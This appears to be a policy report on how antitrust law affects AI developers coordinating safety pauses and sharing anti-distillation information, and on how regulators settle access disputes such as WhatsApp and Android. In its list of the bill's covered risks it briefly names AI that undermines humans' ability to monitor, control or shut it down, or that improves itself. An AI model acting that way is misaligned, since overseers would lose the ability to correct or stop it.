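Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade somehow, so courts read the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. They use two tests to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Courts usually judge agreements between companies under the rule of reason. The claimant must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies then try to show that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the claimant can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits. This process can take years.

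Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, or illegal in themselves, and hear no justification for them. The best-known kind is price-fixing, and another is an agreement to limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could see a joint pause as an output limit, because the companies would be agreeing not to supply new models. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily treat output limits as illegal per se. The Court still applied the rule of reason in that case, because teams can't play football without agreeing on some things. AI developers would find it harder to claim the same treatment, since each can build a model without its rivals.

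A safety argument might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association forbade its members to bid against each other on price. It argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by leading to poor engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, and an industry could not reverse that decision.

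Safety can still matter under this ruling. Developers could argue that common tests benefit competition by helping customers compare models. They can't easily argue that competition to build more capable models is itself too dangerous, which is nearly the whole argument for pacing. Felstead sees some room for an exception, because the risks from AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any deal. A court might be more lenient towards a pause triggered by a failed safety test and monitored by outsiders. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out. A company that loses an antitrust case pays three times the claimants' losses.

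### Why an effective pause is hard to defend

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published a letter calling on all AI labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

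Felstead regards a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett as the most developed proposal for doing this. It has five steps:

1. Developers have their models tested for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for a way to contain it.
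5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

The legal risk depends mostly on why the other developers pause at the third step. In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. This raises little concern under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers only agreements, but it also means that no developer has committed to pausing.

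The developers could instead sign a contract to pause. This would give each some assurance that the others will pause too, but it would also be a written agreement to hold back products, which a court could treat as illegal per se.

A third version replaces the joint contract with separate ones. Each developer hires the same auditor, who runs the tests and tells everyone when to stop. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Courts have found conspiracies despite separate contracts before. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, although each publisher had its own contract with Apple.

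The racing game shows why developers need firm commitments, notice of failures, checks on each other and some penalty for cheating if a pause is to work. But a claimant has to prove that the companies agreed and what they agreed to, and a well-drafted contract with these terms would prove both.

A company that slows down alone, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, avoids the antitrust problem. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (Világgazdaság, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and that the delay may please investors. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, but only 27% of that went on serving paid use, with the rest going on training, research, free users and other things. A slowdown could therefore raise profits as well as safety, and if all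 the leading developers slowed together, none would have to worry about losing customers to the others. For this reason, antitrust officials are wary of rivals who agree to do less, even when their reasons are sincere.

### Distillation

Fear of antitrust law may already have slowed cooperation against distillation. In early 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff's office, includes Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. OpenAI told Congress that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. US officials estimate that unauthorized distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in annual profit, according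 to a person quoted in the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

A company that sees only its own traffic may miss a campaign spread across several developers. It would help if companies shared suspicious account details, network addresses, patterns of behaviour, and scrambled versions of prompts that let them spot a match without reading each other's customers' messages. The three companies share some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum, but in April 2026 they were still unsure how much the law allowed, according to comments the International Center for Law & Economics sent to the antitrust agencies.

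Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in August 2026, makes the fullest argument that antitrust law discourages developers from cooperating on security. It quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, that members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all. He also said that distillation had helped to cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. The article adds that a researcher who finds a weakness may need to warn a rival within days, but lawyers take much longer to approve the conversation.

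Meserole's testimony is good evidence that the companies' lawyers were cautious, but weaker evidence that the law required caution, since several former enforcers think the law permits this kind of work. The companies also have a commercial reason to want help against cheaper imitators. The article was written by people who had drafted their own legislative proposal and advised the sponsors of the bill it recommends. It does acknowledge that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

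Information alone may not stop distillation. Just Security suggests that developers could delay copying by first releasing their most capable models only to trusted partners. But if three companies had similar models and one released its model to everyone, Chinese labs could copy that one. The restriction would work only if all three companies kept to it, but a restriction they all keep to starts to resemble an illegal limit on output. The dispute over copying then becomes a coordination failure, and fixing it raises the same legal problem as a pause.

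### The Schiff–Banks bill

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would exempt some agreements between AI developers from antitrust law. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026. A Democrat and a Republican also sponsored it in the House.

**Covered risks.** The exemption applies only to six kinds of risk:

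- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distills or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with significant effects on security or public health and safety.
- AI substantially reduces the ability of those responsible for it to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
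- AI improves itself, or greatly helps other AI to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
- AI is open to unauthorised access that creates one of these risks or benefits one of the four countries.

The list covers most of what Amodei fears. It leaves out many ordinary harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, so developers could not use the exemption to agree on how to handle them.

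The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance about a covered risk if they did so in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with it. An action would meet that test if no more than an insubstantial part of it served any other purpose. A company that received information would need reasonable internal controls on using it for anything else. Price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts and swapping price or cost information would stay illegal. The boycott rule could complicate joint efforts against distillation. If one developer circulated a list of suspect accounts and all the others closed them, an innocent customer might call the result a boycott.

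Companies could also agree to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI, again only to reduce a covered risk. This clause matters most for pacing because it protects the kind of agreement that courts are most likely to condemn. The list of conduct that stays illegal applies only to the information-sharing clause, so the main constraint on developers who agreed to a delay would be having to prove their purpose.

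Under the bill, companies would have to describe the risk and the planned restriction in writing to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division before beginning a joint delay. They would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for the delay. Officials would have to keep the notice secret, so a company left out of an agreement among larger rivals, such as Cohere, might learn of it only when those rivals' new models failed to appear.

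**Burden of proof.** The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company can still be sued and must then prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for the exempted purpose. This could be hard for a developer whose delay also saved it billions of dollars in computing. Even if saving money was not its purpose, claimants would search its emails for signs that it was.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that violated antitrust law. The companies would lose their protection from such an order if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that the agreement was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall, as might happen if a pause by American developers let a Chinese one overtake them. Higher prices or worse products for customers would not be enough to end the protection.

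The bill facilitates agreements between developers without requiring them. It makes a risky agreement lawful, and a court order is available if the agreement turns out to do harm. But the order can be used only against harmful coordination. If developers talked for a year and agreed on nothing, the bill would give officials no power to make them slow down.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators got a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies into the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026. Whether the final version will include it is unclear. Congress was still negotiating the bill in late November and hoped to pass it by the end of the year. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* discusses chip exports and model safety in its account of those talks, but does not mention an antitrust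 exemption. If the exemption doesn't pass before a new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to start again.

### Whether developers need an exemption

Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, quoted by Mondaq, says that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies also worry that an exemption would strengthen the largest developers.

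Others think an exemption is unnecessary. The former antitrust enforcer Jonathan Kanter says the law doesn't prohibit genuine safety work, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane made a similar point about the September talks on common standards.

Lehane and Felstead can both be right, because they are discussing different agreements. Under existing law, developers can probably design a common test, share technical warnings and certify auditors, as long as they don't use the work to exclude competitors. An agreement about how fast to build is much riskier. Ferguson's objection is also stronger against the broad exemption that Law360 reports AI companies have sought than against the Senate bill, which includes a list of risks and a burden of proof. But the bill has no rule about who may join an agreement, and the smaller companies worry about being excluded.

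### The slowdown lawsuit

Six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly on 12 September, when Amodei made his proposal and the other leaders publicly endorsed it. They say subscribers will get less for their money as a result.

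The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to collective restraint replacing individual accountability, which Huamani quotes them as calling a "shortcut". Their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", quoted by CBS News, closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

The subscribers still have to prove that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors alone is not enough. The other leaders' replies to Amodei differed in substance, which may help the companies. But an illegal agreement need not be written or secret, and the subscribers may uncover private messages if the case gets far enough for the companies to have to hand over documents.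 The subscribers would also have to show that the slowdown harmed them, which will be hard if new models keep arriving.

Companies take such cases seriously because the potential damages are large. In a hypothetical case, if a court found that a slowdown had cost 20 million subscribers $2 a month for six months, their loss would be $240 million, and the companies would owe three times that, or $720 million.

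So far the dispute has been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and send it to private arbitration, which the subscribers opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to separate the claims against SpaceXAI (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling did not decide whether the companies had agreed to anything. But the lawsuit has already shown that a few supportive public remarks can be enough to get a company sued, which may make executives less willing to respond to the next such proposal.

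### Other ways to make coordination lawful

Officials have several alternatives to the Schiff–Banks bill. They differ mainly in who could still sue.

| Route | Who could still sue over a joint delay |
| --- | --- |
| Agency guidance | Private claimants and states, and the agencies themselves if they change their minds |
| Business review letter | Private claimants, states and the FTC, and the Justice Department if it withdraws the letter |
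| State-supervised coordination | Possibly other states, under their own laws |
| Schiff–Banks bill | Anyone, but the companies would have a defence |
| Duty to slow down, set by Congress | Nobody on antitrust grounds, if the companies only did what the law required |

**Guidance** is the quickest to produce. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and CEI, a free-market research group, complained that they offered no replacement. In February 2026, the agencies opened a joint inquiry into what new guidance should cover. According to ProMarket, they specifically mentioned emerging technologies and data sharing. Officials could start from their 2014 statement on cyber threats, but Mondaq points out that the statement doesn't necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development.

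The 2014 statement also left enough doubt that in December 2015, 20 months later, Congress passed a law protecting the same kind of sharing. That was fast for Congress, but AI changes a lot in 20 months. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, that length would double five times in 20 months, a 32-fold increase.

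**Business review letters** state whether the Justice Department intends to challenge a plan that a company has described to it. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) describes how the department relaunched the programme on 8 July 2026 and four weeks later withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. That letter had lasted 39 years, so developers planning a six-month pause need not worry much about withdrawal. Delay is a bigger concern, because a letter often takes months and a dangerous capability may need a response within days. The department could help by promising quick answers to requests about AI safety and publishing the first few as examples.

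Developers might also use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits the damages companies can owe for a joint research project if they notify the government. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that this law gives pacing agreements only partial protection. The law also suits formal joint ventures better than an urgent call between researchers.

**State-supervised coordination** relies on the doctrine of state-action immunity, under which federal antitrust law does not apply to a state's own decision to replace competition with regulation. Private companies can share the immunity if the state has clearly adopted a policy of limiting competition and its officials actively supervise what the companies do. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that states could use this immunity to let AI companies coordinate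 on safety.

In 2015 the Supreme Court denied antitrust immunity to North Carolina's dental board, which had ordered people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. Most of the board's members were practising dentists, and no state official had reviewed the order. A standards body run by frontier developers would have the same weakness if a state endorsed it but did not supervise it. Officials would have to examine the terms of any delay and be able to reject them, and few states employ people who could do that for frontier AI. State supervision would protect smaller companies more than the Schiff–Banks bill would, but a delay agreed under California's supervision would affect customers everywhere, so other states might still object.

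**A duty set by Congress** would remove the need for an agreement. If a law required developers to stop when a model reached a specified level of danger, each company would be obeying the law rather than coordinating with competitors. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and also the least likely in the near term. The law would bind companies that refuse to coordinate, which no exemption can do, and it would leave the decision about speed to elected officials instead of the companies that profit from it. However, Congress would have to define the danger in advance, and any mistake in the definition would affect every developer.

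Guidance is a sensible first step for distillation and technical warnings, where the law is probably already favourable and companies mostly need reassurance. It would work poorly for a joint slowdown, because federal officials cannot bind private claimants or the states. A government that wants developers to be able to agree on a slowdown needs legislation or real supervision, and should start on them well before it expects to need them.

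### The position in the European Union

European law has a similar ban but states its exception more clearly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit or control "technical development". An agreement can be exempt if it contributes to technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition. Developers could argue that safer models are a form of progress, but they would have to prove it, and a general pause would be harder to justify than a common test.

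A case about carmakers suggests which agreements between AI developers might be unlawful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement. The Commission accepted other parts of the companies' technical cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tank of exhaust-cleaning fluid. An agreement between AI developers to make their products safer would differ from the carmakers' agreement, which made cars less clean than they could have been. But the decision shows that the Commission will treat slower technical progress as a harm in its own right, even when companies have not fixed prices.

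## How regulators decide disputes over access between rivals

Competition law restricts agreements between AI developers but seldom requires them to do business with each other. A company can usually refuse to sell to a rival, and a regulator that wants to compel a sale needs either a special power or an unusually strong case. Telecoms regulators have had a special power for decades, because a phone service is of little use if its customers can't call people on other networks.

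### A telephone dispute from start to finish

In 2009 BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, changed what it charged mobile networks for connecting calls to 080 numbers. These calls were free from a landline, but mobile networks often charged their customers for them. Under BT's new scheme, the more a network charged the caller, the more it had to pay BT. The networks objected, and negotiations failed.

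Either side in an access dispute can refer it to Ofcom, which expects evidence that the companies have tried to settle. Under its *Dispute Resolution Guidelines* (2011), Ofcom can also invite companies to refer some disputes about network access.

Ofcom then decides whether to take the case under a section of the Communications Act, *Action by OFCOM on dispute reference*. If no regulatory condition already requires the access, Ofcom may turn the dispute away because it has other priorities or too few staff. If a condition does require it, Ofcom must take the case unless mediation or some other method is available, fits Ofcom's statutory duties, and is likely to bring a prompt and satisfactory result. If that method hasn't resolved the dispute after four months, either company can bring it back to Ofcom.

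Under the Act's *Procedure for resolving disputes*, Ofcom must decide a case within four months of taking it, except in exceptional circumstances. A company that wants to stall can therefore gain roughly eight months, four in mediation and four while Ofcom decides. Ofcom can declare each side's rights, set the terms of a deal, order a company to enter into one, and order repayment of an overcharge. It must give its reasons and publish the decision, apart from commercial secrets, according to the *Communications Act 2003 Explanatory Notes*.

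Article 26 of the European Electronic Communications Code, the EU's main telecoms law, creates much the same procedure. National regulators have four months to issue a binding decision. They may leave a dispute to mediation, but a company can return to the regulator after four months if nobody has settled the dispute or taken it to court.

Ofcom ruled against BT's 080 charges in February 2010. BT appealed to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which overturned Ofcom's decision in 2011. The Court of Appeal restored it in 2012, but the Supreme Court sided with BT in July 2014. The court held that BT's contracts allowed it to set the charges, and that Ofcom could not reject them just because it was unsure they would benefit consumers. Although Ofcom had decided promptly, the companies waited more than four years to learn that its decision was wrong.

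Parliament narrowed these appeals in 2017. The tribunal now asks whether Ofcom acted lawfully and rationally, and no longer reconsiders the whole case. This should make appeals faster, but the tribunal will probably correct fewer mistakes like the one over BT's charges.

An AI regulator could copy the deadlines more easily than the expertise. Ofcom knows a lot about what it costs to carry a call, and calls changed little between 2005 and 2010. Nobody has comparable data on what an AI company should pay to use a rival's model or app store. A regulator that offers binding decisions should also expect plenty of work. Ofcom opened a record number of dispute enquiries in 2009 and described these disputes as usually highly contentious.

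### Making both sides name a reasonable price

A regulator that sets prices can encourage companies to exaggerate their positions. Suppose a platform wants $10 million a year for access and an AI developer offers $2 million. If the regulator tends to split the difference, the price will be $6 million. The platform can raise it to $8 million by asking for $14 million, and the developer can lower it by offering less.

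In final-offer arbitration, each side submits one offer and the arbitrator must choose one of them unchanged. American baseball has used this method for players' salaries since 1974. Suppose a developer offers $2 million for access, the platform asks for $10 million, and the arbitrator thinks $5 million is fair. The developer wins because its offer is closer to $5 million. The platform would have won if it had asked for $7 million. If the developer had expected that, it should have offered $4 million.

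In practice, neither side knows exactly what the arbitrator will consider fair. Suppose both think any figure from $3 million to $7 million is equally likely, and the developer offers $3 million. The platform's prospects then depend on how much it asks for.

| Platform asks for | Chance the arbitrator picks it | Average price the platform can expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $6 million | 62.5% | $4.88 million |
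| $7 million | 50% | $5.00 million |
| $8 million | 37.5% | $4.88 million |
| $10 million | 12.5% | $3.88 million |

The platform does best by asking for $7 million, and the developer's best response is to offer $3 million. This narrows the gap between them from $8 million to $4 million. Each side has an even chance of losing at the hearing, so both have a good reason to settle before it.

The remaining gap comes from the parties' uncertainty about the arbitrator. If they knew the fair figure was between $4 million and $6 million, they would offer exactly those amounts. The method would therefore work best where similar deals exist to guide expectations, and AI access has few. It also suits a dispute about one number. If the offers include security rules, usage limits and rights over data, the arbitrator might have to accept a bad security rule to get a sensible price. A regulator could avoid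 this by settling the other terms first and leaving only the price to arbitration.

### Australia's news code

Australia wrote final-offer arbitration into its News Media Bargaining Code, which covers payments from digital platforms to news publishers. In 2019 the country's competition authority found that Google and Facebook had far more bargaining power than the publishers. That December the government asked the authority to help the two sides agree on voluntary codes by November 2020. They made little progress on payment, the main issue. In April 2020, as advertising income collapsed in the pandemic, the government gave up on voluntary codes and ordered a mandatory one.

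Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia over the code, and in February 2021 Facebook blocked news there for about a week, along with some health and emergency pages. Parliament passed the code that month after the government softened it. The Treasurer, Australia's finance minister, can designate a platform, which then has to bargain with publishers and go to arbitration if talks and mediation fail. But the Treasurer must first consider whether the platform has already contributed significantly to Australian news through commercial deals.

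A Treasury review in late 2022 counted more than 30 agreements between publishers and Google or Facebook, although the government had not designated any platform and no arbitrator had heard a case. This is probably the clearest example of the threat of intervention producing deals. The government had already passed the law, so the companies didn't need to guess whether it would legislate.

The threat of designation worked less well for smaller publishers, and it weakened over time. A platform could avoid designation without paying everyone, so it had some freedom to choose whom to pay. Facebook refused to make deals with the public broadcaster SBS and the academic news site The Conversation. In March 2024 Meta, Facebook's owner, announced that it would not renew its Australian deals. Designation was by then a weak threat, because Meta could respond by dropping news altogether, as it had in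 Canada in 2023. In December 2024 the government proposed a charge that would apply to large platforms whether or not they carried news, and that they could reduce by paying publishers.

French regulators have tried to prevent that kind of escape. In July 2026 they ordered Meta to negotiate with publishers and disclose revenue figures, and forbade it to make news less prominent or attractive in the meantime. The Paris Court of Appeal rejected Meta's challenge in October, according to *Meta loses appeals against interim measures imposed by French regulators* (2026). The Australian and French cases suggest that regulators in AI disputes should ask early whether the stronger company could withdraw, and how that would affect everyone else.

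### Thirteen years to choose a plug

The EU gave the mobile phone industry much longer than Australia gave its platforms. In June 2009, under pressure from the European Commission, ten companies including Apple, Nokia and Samsung signed a memorandum promising phones that could use a common charger based on micro-USB. The agreement quickly had some effect, and the Commission later found that the number of phone charger types had fallen from about 30 to three.

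The memorandum let a company keep its own socket if it offered an adaptor, which Apple did. The memorandum lapsed after a few years. The industry offered a new version in 2018, but the Commission considered it inadequate because it still allowed proprietary sockets. The Commission proposed a law in September 2021, and the EU adopted it in late 2022. Phones had to comply from 28 December 2024, more than fifteen years after the memorandum.

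Legislators adopted the law only about fourteen months after the Commission proposed it, so most of the delay came from waiting for the industry. The Commission estimated that the law would save consumers up to €250 million a year on unnecessary chargers. That cost of waiting was real but fairly harmless, because a person with the wrong cable can buy another.

Waiting also had an advantage. If the EU had passed a law in 2009, it would probably have required micro-USB, which is slower and more fragile than USB-C, the plug the eventual law requires. The USB-C specification did not exist until 2014. AI regulators also risk imposing a standard that soon looks outdated. They could reduce that risk by requiring a company to give rivals the same access its own products get, without specifying the technology. However, a small AI company that loses access to its customers can't wait fifteen years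 for a better standard.

### Meta and rival assistants on WhatsApp

On 15 October 2025, Meta announced new terms for the interface that connects businesses to its messaging service, WhatsApp. The terms banned general-purpose AI assistants made by other companies. The ban took effect for existing services on 15 January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only such assistant on WhatsApp. Kirkwood (2026) notes in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* that OpenAI had reported 50 million people using ChatGPT on WhatsApp.

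Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built its own assistant into WhatsApp. It widened the case to include the ban and imposed interim measures, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy. Brazil's authority also obtained an exemption for users in Brazil. The European Commission opened an investigation that December after complaints from three small companies, including the American maker of the assistant Poke.

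The Commission can impose interim measures if it shows that the company has "at first sight" broken competition law and that there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It had used this power only once since its current procedural rules took effect in 2004, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. In 2001, it used interim measures to order IMS Health, a pharmaceutical data company, to license rivals to use its way of organising sales data, but a court suspended the order and the Commission later withdrew it.

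As the case advanced, Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee in March 2026, but the Commission considered the fee so high that it amounted to another ban. In May Meta offered a month of free access, as Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. If Meta disobeys, it can face fines of up to 10% of annual turnover plus daily penalties, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

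The order came a little over six months after the Commission opened its case and almost five months after the ban took full effect. That is slow for an emergency measure, but ordinary investigations of this kind take almost four years on average, according to a study that Kirkwood cites. The order will last until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

The Commission could act this quickly partly because it had no new system to design. Teresa Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, stressed that Meta only had to return to what it had been doing until January. The legal argument was also easier than in many access cases. When a dominant company refuses access for the first time, the authority generally has to show that rivals can't do without that access. The threshold is lower when a company withdraws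 access it had already given, as Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains.

Meta's best argument is that rivals can reach people in other ways, such as through app stores and their own websites. This is fairly convincing for OpenAI, which reaches far more people through its own app than through WhatsApp, but less so for a small assistant that people use mainly through messaging apps. Meta also complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a service that ordinary European businesses pay for, and said it would appeal, according to The Telegraph India's *European Union orders Meta to open WhatsApp to OpenAI*.

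A reasonable fee might have protected those small companies at less cost to Meta, but the Commission would have had to calculate it while the ban continued. If the order turns out to be wrong, Meta will have lost some fees, but a startup that closes during a four-year investigation won't benefit from a later ruling against Meta. In the full decision, published in October, the Commission also rejected Meta's claims that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The Commission is still investigating whether Meta broke the law.

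### Opening Android and Google's search data

The Commission used the Digital Markets Act (DMA) against Google, rather than the ordinary competition law it used against Meta. The DMA places standing duties on the largest digital platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, so the Commission doesn't have to prove each time that a refusal of access harmed competition. AI assistants are not clearly covered by the DMA, and Houthoff's *A rare show of force* gives this as one reason the Commission did not use it against Meta. Google has duties under the DMA because of its Android operating system and its search engine, but those duties also help rival AI companies that need access to either.

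Since March 2024, Google has had to let other companies' services work with Android as well as its own do, and to offer rival search engines anonymised data about what people search for and click on. Its search data offer removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Hardly anyone accepted it. After two years of talks, the Commission decided it would be faster to write the terms itself.

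The Commission opened two proceedings on 27 January 2026 and issued binding decisions on 16 July, within the six months allowed. The decisions specify what Google has to do. They carry no fines because they do not find that Google broke the law, but the Commission can fine Google if it fails to comply.

Under the European Commission's decision on Android, AI assistants that compete with Google's should be able to respond to a voice command, see what is on the screen if the user permits it, and take actions in other apps. The Commission counts eleven features covered by the decision. About 60% of EU users have an Android device, according to its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

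Google must share search data with search engines and with chatbots that search the web. It must first remove names, account details and rare words, and place each user in a group of at least 1,000 similar users. Google can charge for the extra cost of sharing plus a limited return on capital, with a higher margin only in exceptional cases. Recipients cannot use the data to train general-purpose AI models, and they need an outside audit before they receive the data.

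To qualify for access, a rival search company must have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have either operated there for two years or raised more than €50 million. These conditions protect people's privacy from careless or fake companies, but they exclude some of the small newcomers that the DMA is meant to help.

Google also keeps considerable control over Android. For five of the most useful features, including reading data from other apps and operating them automatically, it can require rivals to pass a certification process that it sets up. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this arrangement because Google will judge its competitors against vague tests, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". In an earlier decision, the Commission refused to give Apple similar discretion. The Commission may well have had a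 good reason to treat assistants differently, since software that can operate every app on a phone could do much more damage than badly made headphones. An independent certifier could check for that danger without giving Google a say over its rivals.

The timetable is the most worrying part. In its April consultation, the European Commission (2026) asked whether its deadlines would let AI companies keep pace with rapid innovation. It had proposed early 2027 for the Android changes. Wolters Kluwer points out that the final decision postponed most of them to the summer of 2027 and the voice-command feature to August 2028. Google must start sharing search data in January 2027, almost three years after its duty began. By then, a rival that needed the data in 2024 may have found another source or closed.

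On 28 September 2026 Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the Android decision, and it also challenged the one on search data. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google requested temporary relief while the court considers the appeals. According to Anews' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* (2026), Google's competition director argued that sharing private searches without adequate safeguards would irreversibly harm users' privacy.

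Google's argument is serious, even though Google benefits from making it. If the anonymisation fails, sharing search data could irreparably harm members of the public, whereas in the WhatsApp case the irreparable harm would have come mainly from waiting. The Commission has planned reviews every two years and can change the anonymisation rules earlier, but neither would undo a leak. A court could reasonably let the Android changes go ahead while it examines the search data more closely.

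### Disputes left to contracts and courts

In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. The chief executive of Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, complained that the company had received less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

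Windsurf found some capacity through other suppliers, let customers use their own Claude accounts, and promoted Google's Gemini. OpenAI's purchase then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's leaders, the AI company Cognition bought the rest in July, and Anthropic restored access. The dispute lasted about six weeks. No authority could have decided in that time whether Anthropic had acted lawfully, and a later decision would have had little to remedy. But Windsurf's customers still had a difficult few weeks, and a startup with less money might not have survived.

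Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude from OpenAI that August mattered less commercially, because OpenAI had excellent models of its own. Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking terms that forbid customers to build competing products, and OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was normal in the industry. Anthropic promised to keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety tests. The public interest lay mainly in the safety tests, so a regulator could have protected them without making Anthropic help a competitor build products.

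In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI and its sister company X went to court instead of a regulator, suing Apple and OpenAI in Texas. They alleged that Apple had shut out rivals by building ChatGPT into the iPhone and favouring it in the App Store. A judge refused to dismiss the case later that year but did not decide who was right. In January 2026, before a trial, Apple announced that Google's Gemini would help power its new version of Siri, so the arrangement xAI had complained about was already changing.

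xAI brought another suit in September 2025, accusing OpenAI of hiring its employees to obtain trade secrets. A federal judge in California dismissed that complaint in February 2026, with permission to file a better one, because it described what the former employees had done but no misconduct by OpenAI itself. A court is a sensible place for such a dispute. It can examine the facts about individual employees, and if xAI wins, money can probably repair most of its loss.

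Courts can also act before a trial. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its shopping agents out of Amazon customers' accounts while Amazon's lawsuit continued, and an appeals court then put the order on hold. The judge's order favoured the platform's owner, unlike the Commission's order against Meta, which favoured the companies seeking access. The claims differed, since Amazon relied mainly on computer-access law. But a judge who hears from only two companies may give less weight to other AI companies and their customers than a competition authority would.

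### Why the cases went different ways

The disputes differ most in how much power the stronger company had and how badly the other company needed it.

| Dispute | Position of the company controlling access | What the other side could use instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WhatsApp | Probably dominant in messaging | Its own app or website, which is harder for small assistants |
| Android features | Controls the system on about 60% of EU users' phones | Very little, since only Google can open these features |
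| Search data | More than 90% of searches in Europe | Much smaller collections of data |
| Claude and Windsurf | One of several leading model developers | Other models, or Claude through other suppliers |
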